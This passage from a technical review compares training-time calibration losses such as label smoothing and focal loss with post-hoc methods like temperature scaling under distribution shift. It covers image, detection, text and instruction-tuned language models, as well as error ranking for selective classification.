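| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.442 | 1.495 | 1.461 | 1.407 | 1.410 |

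MMCE was worse than plain training in all five settings. Focal loss clearly helped in one setting, CIFAR-100 with the Wide-ResNet, and clearly hurt in one, Tiny-ImageNet. It was also worse than cross-entropy on all three tabular datasets.

Neighborhood Smoothing, Horowitz and Gal's own method, improved on cross-entropy in these five settings and in all six others, though the gains outside images were small. It changes predictions relative to one another, which a single temperature cannot do. When Horowitz and Gal joined examples to random others instead of their nearest neighbours, test cross-entropy was higher in all three comparisons, so the gain depends on which predictions the method brings together. On corrupted images, the method had lower ECE than plain training in four of the five settings and higher accuracy in all five.

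In studies of corrupted images, calibration losses often beat a temperature-scaled cross-entropy network. But many of those comparisons applied temperature scaling only to the cross-entropy network. The networks trained with calibration losses kept whatever underconfidence their loss had given them, which helps under corruption. Roschewitz and colleagues gave both kinds of network the same correction, and the advantage disappeared. Both sets of results can therefore be right, but the results with equal correction are the better guide for someone who can recalibrate.

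The evidence is weaker for losses that treat some examples differently from others. Roschewitz and colleagues tested label smoothing, the entropy penalty and focal loss, but not the penalties on calibration error or the targeted smoothing of Qin and colleagues. Targeted smoothing did better than uniform smoothing on corrupted images, so its advantage might survive recalibration on natural shifts too, but the results on these eight tasks do not establish whether it would.

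### Object detectors and segmentation

Research on object detectors has been more favourable to calibration losses. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (2023) reports that its training loss reduced calibration error more than strong baselines did, on the detector's own domain and on others. *Beyond Classification* (2023) describes training-time methods as better than post-hoc ones at handling domain shift.

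Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues argued in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (2024) that the comparisons behind this view had put post-hoc methods at a disadvantage, because earlier papers had often fitted temperature scaling on a different dataset from the one used to train the detector. They repeated this setup with isotonic regression and the detector Deformable DETR, trained and tested on COCO, a large collection of images of everyday scenes. They measured calibration with D-ECE, which replaces accuracy in ECE with precision, the share of detections that are correct.

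| Method | Data for the post-hoc fit | D-ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR, uncorrected | none | 12.8 |
| Cal-DETR, a training-time method | none | 8.7 |
| Isotonic regression | Objects365, another dataset | 14.2 |
| Isotonic regression | COCO | 1.3 |

Isotonic regression was far better than the training-time method when fitted on data from the right source, but worse than no correction when the data came from the wrong source.

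Kuzucu and colleagues found two other problems. The first is that many papers count only detections with a confidence above 0.30. Cal-DETR was the best method at that threshold, but temperature scaling was clearly better at all the others tested. The second is that some baselines were trained too little. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, Cal-DETR originally had a D-ECE of 8.4%, against 13.8% for the plain detector. After Kuzucu and colleagues trained both for longer on larger images, Cal-DETR had a D-ECE of 4.0% and the plain detector 2.9%, and the plain detector was also more accurate.

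These are mostly corrections to results on the detector's own domain. The failure with Objects365 suggests that post-hoc calibration itself may be unreliable under natural shifts, since a user whose data have changed is also applying a correction fitted on one source to data from another.

Work on semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, points to the same weakness. *DA-Cal* (2026) found that the best temperatures for the source and target domains differed notably, so a temperature fitted before the shift will be wrong after it. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) compared several post-hoc remedies on street scenes. Local temperature scaling, which uses a small network to predict a separate temperature for each pixel from the image and the logits, worked best under strong shift. On ACDC, a dataset of driving in bad weather and at night, it beat ordinary temperature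 scaling for some models even when the latter used images from the test domain.

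## Text classifiers and language models

Natural shifts also affect text classifiers, for example when one trained on film reviews is used on restaurant reviews. Researchers usually build these classifiers by fine-tuning a network pretrained on large amounts of general text. Pretraining tends to improve calibration, so a calibration loss has less overconfidence to correct than in many image networks trained from scratch.

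### Label smoothing on BERT and RoBERTa

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned the pretrained networks BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks. They tested each network on the dataset it was fine-tuned on and on another dataset with the same task but different text.

| Task | Training data | Shifted test data | RoBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | SNLI | MNLI, several genres | 91% → 79% |
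| Do two sentences mean the same? | Quora questions | Tweets | 91% → 87% |
| Which of four continuations is most plausible? | SWAG | HellaSWAG, designed to be hard for pretrained networks | 82% → 42% |

They compared plain training with label smoothing of 0.1, spread over the wrong classes only. The next table gives ECE in percent before and after temperature scaling, averaged over five runs. They set the temperatures using in-domain data.

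| Test data | BERT, plain | BERT, smoothed | RoBERTa, plain | RoBERTa, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.5 → 1.1 | 7.1 → 8.4 | 1.9 → 0.8 | 6.4 → 8.7 |
| MNLI (shifted) | 7.0 → 3.6 | 3.7 → 4.1 | 3.6 → 1.5 | 4.5 → 5.9 |
| Quora | 2.7 → 1.0 | 6.3 → 8.2 | 2.3 → 0.9 | 6.1 → 8.7 |
| Tweets (shifted) | 8.5 → 7.2 | 6.3 → 5.8 | 9.6 → 7.9 | 8.9 → 5.3 |
| SWAG | 2.5 → 0.9 | 10.0 → 10.9 | 1.8 → 0.8 | 8.8 → 11.4 |
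| HellaSWAG (shifted) | 12.6 → 12.8 | 5.7 → 5.3 | 11.9 → 11.2 | 2.1 → 2.2 |

Before temperature scaling, label smoothing raised in-domain ECE in all six cases, by 3.6 to 7.5 points, and lowered ECE on shifted data in five of six. The in-domain ECEs with smoothing are about what one would expect from a network that fits the smoothed targets. If a network is right on 90% of SNLI and matches the smoothed probabilities exactly, its mean confidence is $0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.815$, or 8.5 points below its accuracy. The same calculation gives gaps of 7 to 9 points across the six cases, and the measured ECEs were 6% to 10%.

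An overall loss of confidence also explains much of the benefit under shift. On SNLI, label smoothing took RoBERTa from roughly 1.9 points overconfident to 6.4 points underconfident, a drop of 8.3 points. On MNLI, the plain network was about 3.6 points overconfident, so the same drop should leave it 4.7 points underconfident, and the measured ECE was 4.5%. For HellaSWAG, this calculation predicts an ECE of 1.4%, and the measured value was 2.1%. It fails on the tweets, where it predicts 1.1% but the measured value was 8.9%. The predictions are less accurate for BERT, particularly on HellaSWAG, where the predicted ECE is near zero and the measured value was 5.7%.

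Temperature scaling of networks trained without label smoothing did better than label smoothing on MNLI, and the two were close on the tweets. Label smoothing did much better only on HellaSWAG. The best temperatures there were 3.6 for BERT and 2.8 for RoBERTa, but the temperatures fitted on SWAG were 0.99 and 1.10, so scaling barely changed the confidences.

Temperature scaling raised the smoothed networks' in-domain ECE in all six cases, although a temperature below 1 should have corrected their underconfidence. Temperatures above 1 would fit this pattern, since ECE also rose on MNLI, where the networks were probably underconfident, and fell on the tweets, where they were probably still overconfident. If the temperatures were above 1, these results don't show how a properly corrected smoothed network would behave under shift.

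### Five losses compared

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, compared more losses on BERT, with six runs each: cross-entropy, the Brier score, label smoothing of 0.1, focal loss with the FLSD-53 schedule, and MMCE. They tested shifts from film to restaurant reviews, from MNLI to SNLI (the reverse of the earlier study), and from SWAG to HellaSWAG. They published the ECEs only as charts, so only the ordering is clear.

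Label smoothing, focal loss and MMCE generally gave better calibration than cross-entropy and the Brier loss. ECE was higher on shifted data than on in-domain data for networks trained with cross-entropy, focal loss or MMCE, but lower for those trained with label smoothing or the Brier loss.

An overall loss of confidence would produce this result for label smoothing, because underconfidence offsets a fall in accuracy. Desai and Durrett's networks trained with label smoothing also had lower ECE under shift on two of their three tasks. This explanation is harder to apply to the Brier loss, which is a proper scoring rule and doesn't lower the target for the correct class.

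Xiao and colleagues recommend focal loss, which had competitively low ECE both in-domain and under shift. Its confidences also best distinguished shifted examples from in-domain ones. To measure this, they set a confidence threshold that 95% of the shifted examples fall below and counted the in-domain examples that also fall below it. Focal loss gave the fewest of these false alarms. Lowering every confidence by the same amount would lower the threshold equally and leave the count unchanged, so focal loss must have altered the order of the confidences. This reordering is useful only if the new domain is harder. False-alarm rates were high for reviews and for sentence inference, probably because BERT still classified the shifted text well, which left little reason for lower confidence.

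They also recommend temperature scaling, which reduced ECE more than dropout or ensembles did, and reduced it most under shift. But they tested the losses without it, so their results don't show whether focal loss keeps its advantage after scaling.

### Instruction tuning

A language model that generates text is also a classifier, because at each step it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a vocabulary that can exceed 200,000 entries. To measure calibration on a multiple-choice question, researchers usually take only the probabilities of the answer options and rescale them to sum to 1.

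Instruction tuning teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions by training it on requests and responses. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that instruction tuning made open models overconfident on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, whichever tuning dataset the developers had used. They then tuned three models on three datasets, with and without label smoothing of 0.1. The table gives ECE on MMLU in percent, without and then with smoothing.

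| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 13.4 → 9.4 | 9.6 → 2.8 | 7.1 → 1.4 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 11.3 → 7.3 | 5.0 → 1.2 | 3.8 → 1.6 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 34.3 → 12.5 | 34.1 → 2.0 | 35.3 → 1.6 |

Smoothing also lowered ECE on two other benchmarks, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, in every setting, and changed accuracy by about a point at most. (The published HellaSwag figures for Mistral-7B and Gemma 2 after tuning on Alpaca are identical, presumably a copying error.)

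Label smoothing did not worsen in-domain calibration in these models as it did in BERT and RoBERTa, possibly because their vocabulary is so large. With 256,000 tokens, smoothing of 0.1 gives the correct answer letter a target of 0.90 and every other token about 0.0000004. After rescaling over four answer letters, the correct one has more than 0.99999, so the smoothed target doesn't force underconfidence among the options the way it does in a three-class classifier. Smoothing more likely helps by limiting how large the logits grow during tuning.

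### Large vocabularies

Smoothing helped less in small models with large vocabularies. Among three sizes of Llama 3, it improved calibration clearly at 8 billion parameters and much less at 3 billion and 1 billion. Huang and colleagues explain this with a limit on how concentrated the predictions can be. The logits are the product of a weight matrix and a hidden vector with $D$ entries. If $\rho$ bounds the scale of both, the correct token's logit can exceed all the others by at most about $\rho\sqrt{D}$. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the largest possible probability is then

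$$\frac{1}{1 + (V-1)\,e^{-\rho\sqrt{D}}}$$

With a maximum gap of 12, for example, the probability cannot exceed 0.84 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens or 0.39 for one of 256,000. A larger $D$ permits a larger gap. On this account, a small model with a large vocabulary cannot become very overconfident, so smoothing has little to correct.

One weakness of the argument is that the limit applies to the whole vocabulary, while the tests measure confidence among a few options. A logit gap of 12 between one answer letter and three others still gives a confidence of 0.99998. Gemma 2 also fits the argument poorly. It is a small model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, yet it was the most overconfident model without smoothing and improved the most with it. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Gemma 2's cap on logit size, but by their own formula, smaller logits should make predictions less concentrated.

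All the benchmarks differ from the tuning data, and the paper treats them as out of distribution in its theoretical part. However, it doesn't measure calibration on held-out tuning data, so it cannot show how much of the benefit remains under shift. Its main comparison also doesn't include a temperature-scaled model.

### Languages missing from the tuning data

A follow-up paper, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), examines a more explicit shift. They tuned models on the same kind of instruction data, mostly in widely used languages, and tested them on GlobalMMLU, which contains the same questions in 42 languages. The table gives averages for two models tuned on OpenHermes. With four options, the maximum entropy is 2 bits.

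| Model | Version | Accuracy (%) | Entropy (bits) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Before tuning | 43.1 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Tuned | 43.9 | 1.35 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Tuned with smoothing | 43.8 | 1.52 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | Before tuning | 32.6 | 1.79 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | Tuned | 37.2 | 0.95 | 31.7 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | Tuned with smoothing | 37.0 | 1.67 | 4.4 |

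In Yoruba, which the tuning data did not include, tuning made the models more confident but not more accurate, and label smoothing prevented much of the increase in confidence. So smoothing on one set of languages can protect calibration in another. It appears to do so by lowering confidence generally, since average entropy rose and average accuracy stayed almost the same.

The gains were smaller on MMLU-ProX, a harder test with up to ten options in 29 languages. Label smoothing lowered Llama's ECE from 16.3% to 14.8% when the model was tuned on Tulu 3, and from 15.9% to 15.3% when it was tuned on OpenHermes.

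### From easy questions to hard ones

The most direct recent test is *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (October 2026). In it, Xie, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on three other question sets. They also introduced EUA-Cal, a method that saves a copy of the model from before fine-tuning or soon after it starts. The training loss then penalises predictions for moving away from either the saved model's predictions or class probabilities based on how close the example is to each class's average in the saved model's feature space. This resembles label smoothing with a different softened target for each example. The table gives ECE, with accuracy in brackets, both in percent and averaged over three runs.

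| Test data | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing, 0.05 | Focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (in-domain) | 6.5 (92.8) | 3.8 (91.9) | 4.3 (91.9) | 1.7 (92.7) |
| SciQ | 6.7 (92.4) | 5.0 (90.9) | 5.5 (91.0) | 2.5 (92.2) |
| ARC-Challenge | 18.3 (79.8) | 18.7 (76.2) | 16.3 (77.0) | 9.3 (77.6) |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.4 (72.1) | 21.8 (72.2) | 19.5 (72.9) | 12.5 (73.1) |

Label smoothing reduced ECE by about 40% in-domain and 14% on CommonsenseQA, but did not reduce it on ARC-Challenge. If every confidence bin is overconfident, mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which shows how each loss affected confidence. This assumption is reasonable for the two harder sets and less certain for the others.

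| Implied mean confidence (%) | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss | EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 99.4 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 94.4 |
| SciQ | 99.2 | 95.9 | 96.4 | 94.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 98.1 | 94.9 | 93.3 | 86.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 97.5 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 85.6 |

Label smoothing lowered confidence by 3.2 to 3.6 points on every set. On ARC-Challenge it also lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, which cancelled the benefit. Focal loss lowered confidence by about 3 points on the easy sets and 5 on the hard ones, so its confidence responded somewhat more to the shift. EUA-Cal's confidence responded most, falling by 8 to 9 points from ARC-Easy to the hard sets, though accuracy fell by 15 to 20. Xie and colleagues did not include temperature scaling in this comparison, so it is unknown how much of the advantage would remain after recalibration.

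### Temperatures and penalties across domains

Many chat models undergo preference alignment, which is additional training on people's judgements of which responses are better. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) report in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that this damages calibration. They propose calibration-aware fine-tuning, which adds an ECE-based penalty when further training would otherwise raise calibration error.

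In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (August 2026) tested this method and several others on four aligned models. They fine-tuned the models on Alpaca's general instructions and tested them on multiple-choice exams. Their own method, CALM, learns a separate scale and shift for each token's logit. Each update aims to fit the training answers and to raise the entropy of predictions on held-out inputs, which need no labels. The table gives ECE in percent.

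| Method | Llama 3.1 | Vicuna | OLMo 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model, uncorrected | 17.8 | 5.8 | 11.2 | 33.5 |
| Temperature from another domain | 25.1 | 9.5 | 6.1 | 27.4 |
| Entropy penalty of fixed weight | 14.3 | 4.8 | 13.9 | 21.0 |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 17.1 | 17.5 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| CALM | 10.5 | 3.8 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| Temperature from the exam domain | 2.2 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

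A temperature fitted on the wrong domain worsened calibration on two of the four models. The fixed entropy penalty improved calibration on three, but cut Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 44.2%. CALM improved calibration on all four, though Mistral's accuracy still fell to 51.6%. A single temperature fitted on exam questions gave lower ECE than CALM on every model and left accuracy unchanged. Fitting a temperature is the simpler remedy when some labelled examples from the new domain are available.

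Jin and colleagues also tested free-form answers, training on one set of factual questions, PopQA, and testing on another, TriviaQA. They sampled several answers to each question and measured the model's confidence as the share that had the same meaning. Mean ECE was 8.5% for the uncorrected models and 6.7% with CALM. It rose to 10.2% with the entropy penalty and to 11.1% with calibration-aware fine-tuning, even though the weight for the fine-tuning was tuned for each model. Label smoothing gave a mean ECE of 65%, and Vicuna's was 100%, which is possible only if the model gives wrong answers with complete confidence. Training had evidently collapsed, so this result suggests that using label smoothing for free-form answers is risky without careful tuning, but it is poor evidence of how a working smoothed model handles the shift.

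## Telling right predictions from wrong ones

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated without helping users decide which of its answers to trust. Suppose a classifier gives every prediction a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021) start from this case in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement*, where they study how calibration losses affect error ranking.

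A network can also be poorly calibrated and still separate its right predictions from its wrong ones. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, with confidence 0.99 on every right prediction and 0.95 on every wrong one. Its ECE is about 18%, yet rejecting every prediction below 0.97 removes all the mistakes. A second network with the same accuracy has confidence 0.80 on all 100 images, so its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.5. Post-hoc calibration can fix the first network's probabilities, but no correction based on confidence alone can rank the second network's predictions, because their confidences are all equal.

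### Selective classification

In selective classification, a system classifies an input only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and passes the rest to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of inputs it classifies, and selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. For example, a classifier might make 100 errors on 1,000 scans. If a threshold of 0.9 accepts 600 scans and 12 of those are misclassified, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 2%. Accepting every scan gives a coverage of 100% and a selective risk of 10%.

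Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it, the AURC, is the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Unlike the AUROC, it depends on the model's accuracy as well as on how well confidence ranks right predictions above wrong ones.

Some very accurate classifiers are poor at giving their errors lower confidence than their correct predictions. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) found that, among public ImageNet models, a large Vision Transformer could reach a 2% error rate while answering 61.9% of images. EfficientNet-V2-XL's error rate never fell below 5%, however few images it answered, and when it answered few images, the rate rose as the confidence threshold became stricter.

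### Ranking under mild natural shift

Singh and colleagues tested calibration losses on CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNet-v2, which other researchers built by repeating the original datasets' collection process. The classes are the same and the images look similar, but accuracy drops. The networks were a VGG-16 for the CIFAR sets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-v2. The table gives ECE and then AUROC, both in percent.

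| Loss | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | ImageNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 11.3 / 86.2 | 16.3 / 83.4 | 8.1 / 85.0 |
| Label smoothing | 6.8 / 77.4 | 11.3 / 74.1 | 3.6 / 83.7 |
| Entropy penalty | 10.2 / 84.3 | 15.6 / 81.9 | 4.5 / 85.3 |
| Focal loss | 10.5 / 80.6 | 14.6 / 77.7 | 4.8 / 83.1 |

On CIFAR-10.1, label smoothing cut ECE from 11.3% to 6.8%, but AUROC fell from 86.2% to 77.4%. If one picks a right and a wrong prediction at random, the wrong one has the higher confidence about 14% of the time with cross-entropy and 23% of the time with smoothing. The Brier score still improved, from 0.245 to 0.236, because the gain in calibration outweighed the loss in ranking.

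Focal loss harmed ranking less, but it also improved calibration much less on the CIFAR sets. On CIFAR-10.1, it lowered ECE by only 0.8 points and lowered AUROC by 5.7 points. The entropy penalty had little effect on either measure there. On ImageNet-v2, all three losses roughly halved ECE, and AUROC changed by less than two points in either direction. The ImageNet figures appear to come from single runs, so the entropy penalty's small gain in AUROC may be noise.

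Label smoothing lowered the same network's AUROC more on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set (from 90.9% to 76.0%) than on the new images, so the shift did not cause the drop.

Singh and colleagues attribute the poorer ranking to lower overall confidence, which brings the scores of right and wrong predictions closer together. That can't be the whole explanation, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. They also derive a formula in which a higher AUROC lowers ECE, but they seem to confuse the classifier's accuracy with the accuracy of a rule that uses confidence to guess whether each prediction is right. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is mean confidence minus accuracy, however well its confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones.

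### More networks, and temperature scaling

*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) compared the losses on more architectures, with three runs each. These are its AUROCs in percent on in-distribution data.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 90.8 | 81.9 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 93.2 | 85.3 | 91.9 |
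| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 92.9 | 84.5 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvMixer | 92.0 | 86.0 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 85.0 | 82.9 | 84.2 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | 87.8 | 86.8 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.5 | 85.3 | 85.6 |

Label smoothing had the lowest AUROC in every row. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, it raised the AURC from 0.0099 to 0.0245, which means the error rate averaged over all coverages rose from about 1.0% to 2.5%. Focal loss lowered that network's ECE from 4.1% to 1.6% and barely worsened its ranking, so better calibration doesn't have to make ranking worse. How much focal loss harms ranking seems to vary with the network, since Singh and colleagues found that it lowered a VGG-16's AUROC by more than six points on the same dataset.

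Zhu and colleagues plotted the confidences and found that label smoothing had lowered confidence in right predictions so far that it overlapped heavily with confidence in wrong ones. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), a follow-up, reports that many popular calibration methods, including some applied after training, make errors harder to detect.

Temperature scaling made little difference to ranking in Zhu and colleagues' tests. A temperature fitted on validation data made ranking slightly worse, and even the best temperature for the test set barely improved it. Temperature can change the order of the confidences only when there are more than two classes, because confidence then also depends on how the other classes share the remaining probability.

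For example, take two images in a task with 1,000 classes. For the first, the second-highest logit is 1 below the top and the rest are far lower. For the second, the other 999 logits are each 8 below the top. At a temperature of 1, their confidences are 0.73 and 0.75. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.62 and 0.05, so the order reverses.

Zhu and colleagues also looked for a training method to improve ranking. They reasoned that a wide gap in confidence between the predicted class and its rivals makes a right prediction harder to overturn when the network's weights change slightly. They therefore combined two methods that steer training towards solutions where small changes in the weights have little effect. One averages the weights from several points late in training, and the other minimises the loss under a small worst-case change to the weights.

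For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the combination raised AUROC from 90.8% to 93.8% and lowered ECE from 4.1% to 0.5%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it raised AUROC by 2.9 to 5.3 points across the four architectures. So calibration and ranking can improve together, at least with a method that does more than soften the targets.

### Why smoothing spares likely errors

Xia and colleagues argue that label smoothing damages ranking because networks fit some inputs much better than others. A network that fitted its targets exactly would keep its predictions in the right order, since the best prediction under the smoothed loss, $(1-\alpha)\eta + \alpha/K$, rises with a class's true probability $\eta$.

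They argue by comparing the gradients of the two losses. Averaged over the possible labels, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p_k - \eta_k$, where $\eta_k$ is the true probability of class $k$. With smoothing, it is $p_k - (1-\alpha)\eta_k - \alpha/K$. Smoothing therefore adds $\alpha\eta_k - \alpha/K$ to the derivative.

For the predicted class, $\eta_k$ is the chance that the prediction is right, or $1 - P_{\text{error}}$. The extra gradient on the top logit is therefore

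$$\alpha(1-P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so a positive value pushes the top logit down. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the push is 0.095 when the chance of error is 5% and 0.040 when it is 60%. Smoothing therefore lowers the top logit less than half as strongly for a likely error as for a likely success. If the two predictions would otherwise have had the same confidence, the likely error tends to end up with higher confidence.

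The same happens with one-hot labels, where each training prediction is either right or wrong. The push on the top logit is 0.0999 when the prediction is right and −0.0001, effectively zero, when it is wrong.

Xia and colleagues checked this on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet by comparing the top logits of right and wrong predictions with similar confidence. The wrong predictions had higher top logits when the model was trained with label smoothing, but the two groups were about the same with cross-entropy.

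The explanation fits ImageNet better than CIFAR-10. Singh and colleagues report that their cross-entropy networks classified 99.99% of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly, compared with about 78% of ImageNet's. Late in training on CIFAR-10, there are therefore hardly any wrong predictions for smoothing to affect less than right ones, yet ranking suffered much more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. The imbalance could harm ranking earlier in training. Another process probably contributes too, such as the loss of the difference between easy and hard images that Wang and colleagues found.

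Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, reach a related conclusion by rewriting the smoothed loss. They show that it equals ordinary cross-entropy plus

$$\alpha\Big(z_y - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k\Big)$$

where $z_y$ is the correct class's logit. This term penalises the correct logit even when another class is ahead. Suppose a four-class network gives logits of 5, 3, 0 and 0, and the second class is correct. The term pulls the 3 down and so widens the lead of the wrong class. Zhou and colleagues call this error amplification. The name overstates it a little, because the cross-entropy part still raises the correct logit and smoothing only slows the correction.

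Their alternative, MaxSup, penalises the largest logit whether or not it is correct, so in this example it pulls the 5 down instead. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-50 had an ECE of 14.5% with MaxSup, 15.8% with label smoothing and 26.0% with cross-entropy, at similar error rates. Zhou and colleagues' main experiments measure accuracy, feature quality and transfer to other tasks, but not error ranking, so they don't show whether MaxSup avoids damaging it.

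### Photographs mixed with sketches

Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a small Vision Transformer on ImageNet, changing only the strength of label smoothing. Smoothing slightly improved accuracy when every prediction was accepted, but the advantage disappeared as coverage (the share of predictions accepted) fell. At a permitted error rate of 1%, the smoothed networks had almost no coverage. Stronger smoothing made the ranking of predictions by confidence worse.

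They found the same kind of damage in street-scene segmentation. In one scene, the smoothed and cross-entropy networks both labelled part of a pavement as road. The cross-entropy network was much less certain of that region than of others, while the smoothed network was highly confident of it. Smoothing also worsened the AURC for film reviews and for two sets of customer data, though less so for the customer data, even at a smoothing strength of 0.6.

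To test the effect of shift, Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes from ImageNet-Sketch. They then accepted the most confident 10% of all predictions, 9,088 in total. This is closer to real use than testing each source separately, because a deployed system has to apply one threshold to all its inputs. The table shows the ResNet-50's results.

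| Training | Sketches accepted | Errors on accepted sketches | Errors on accepted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1,148 | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Smoothing, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 1,666 | 17.8% | 2.3% |
| Smoothing, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 2,280 | 24.1% | 3.3% |
| Smoothing, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 2,362 | 27.4% | 3.8% |

Label smoothing increased both the number of sketches accepted and the share of those that were misclassified. At the common strength of 0.1, the overall error rate on accepted images was 5.2%, compared with 1.8% for cross-entropy. At 0.3 it was 10.0%. The pattern was weaker for the Vision Transformer, whose error rate on accepted sketches was 6.3% with cross-entropy and 11.9%, 13.9% and 20.0% with the three strengths of smoothing.

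These figures complicate the case for label smoothing under shift. In several earlier comparisons, smoothing brought mean confidence on shifted data closer to accuracy. Here the network fits the shifted images poorly, and when trained with smoothing, it ranks too many of its mistakes on them above correct answers on ordinary photographs.

### Normalising the logits after training

Cattelan and Silva found a repair that needs no retraining. It replaces confidence with a normalised version of the largest logit:

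$$s = \frac{\max_k (z_k - \bar z)}{\big(\sum_j |z_j - \bar z|^p\big)^{1/p}}$$

Here $\bar z$ is the mean of the logits, and $p$ is a small whole number chosen on labelled held-out data to give the lowest AURC. The prediction doesn't change. On ImageNet, about 500 labelled images, fewer than one per class, were enough to choose $p$ well.

They tested this on 84 public ImageNet classifiers. It clearly improved selective classification for 58 of them, and they recommend keeping the ordinary confidence for the rest. EfficientNet-V2-XL, which could not reach a 2% error rate before, now reached it at 55.3% coverage, and its AUROC rose from 77.3% to 87.4%. Choosing a temperature by AURC raised that model's AUROC to 86.1%, while ordinary temperature scaling raised it to only 81.1%. After the repair, a model's accuracy almost entirely determined how well it did at selective classification.

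Xia and colleagues explain why the method helps some models and not others. In a network trained with label smoothing, wrong predictions tend to have a higher top logit than correct predictions of equal confidence. Softmax loses this information because it depends only on the differences between logits, but the normalised score recovers it.

For example, suppose one prediction over 1,000 classes has leading logits of 10 and 8, another has 12 and 10.25, and the other 998 logits in each are near zero. Both have a confidence of about 0.85, but with $p = 5$ the first has a normalised score of 0.945 and the second 0.928. The method therefore ranks the second prediction lower, and in a smoothed network it is more likely to be wrong.

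In a network trained with cross-entropy alone, right and wrong predictions of equal confidence have similar top logits, so the top logit gives the score no extra information. This fits the results of Xia and colleagues, who found large gains for networks trained with label smoothing and almost none for those trained without it.

Xia and colleagues proved that the score falls as logits rise when the same amount is added to every logit and all of them are positive. Subtracting the mean would cancel such a shift. In practice the mean was already close to zero, and the difference lay in how far the top few logits stood above the rest, as in the example. They also confirmed on real predictions that the score usually fell as the top logit rose, so the explanation is well supported even though the proof doesn't cover the method as used.

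In Cattelan and Silva's experiments, normalisation most improved the less confident models, although they had expected it to help by correcting overconfidence. They suspected that training methods that soften the labels were the cause. Xia and colleagues then checked the training code of several model families, including EfficientNet-V2, whose confidence scores had been poor at separating right predictions from wrong ones. They found that the code used label smoothing, which some of the papers introducing these models had not mentioned.

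The gains carried over to shifted images. Cattelan and Silva chose $p$ on clean ImageNet, then applied the normalised score to corrupted images and to ImageNet-v2. A ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 80.8% on clean images and 58.9% at the second level of corruption. Rejecting uncertain images could restore its accuracy to 80.8% while keeping 52.3% of the corrupted images with ordinary confidence, or 58.6% with the normalised score. On ImageNet-v2, the normalised score raised coverage, the share of images kept, from 76.2% to 78.7%.

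### What normalisation leaves undone

The normalised score only ranks predictions, so a score of 0.945 doesn't mean that 94.5% of such predictions are right. Cattelan and Silva also tried feeding the normalised logits into softmax, which produces probabilities. That version ranked errors nearly as well, but it did not significantly improve calibration and sometimes harmed it.

A system can use the normalised score to decide which predictions to accept, and report a separately calibrated probability for those. It may then reject one prediction while accepting another that has a lower calibrated probability. Calibrating the score itself, for instance with isotonic regression on held-out data, would avoid this conflict.

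Some errors also still rank high in confidence after normalisation. In one street scene that Xia and colleagues examined, this happened with a large misclassified region, and a network trained with cross-entropy was confident about it too.

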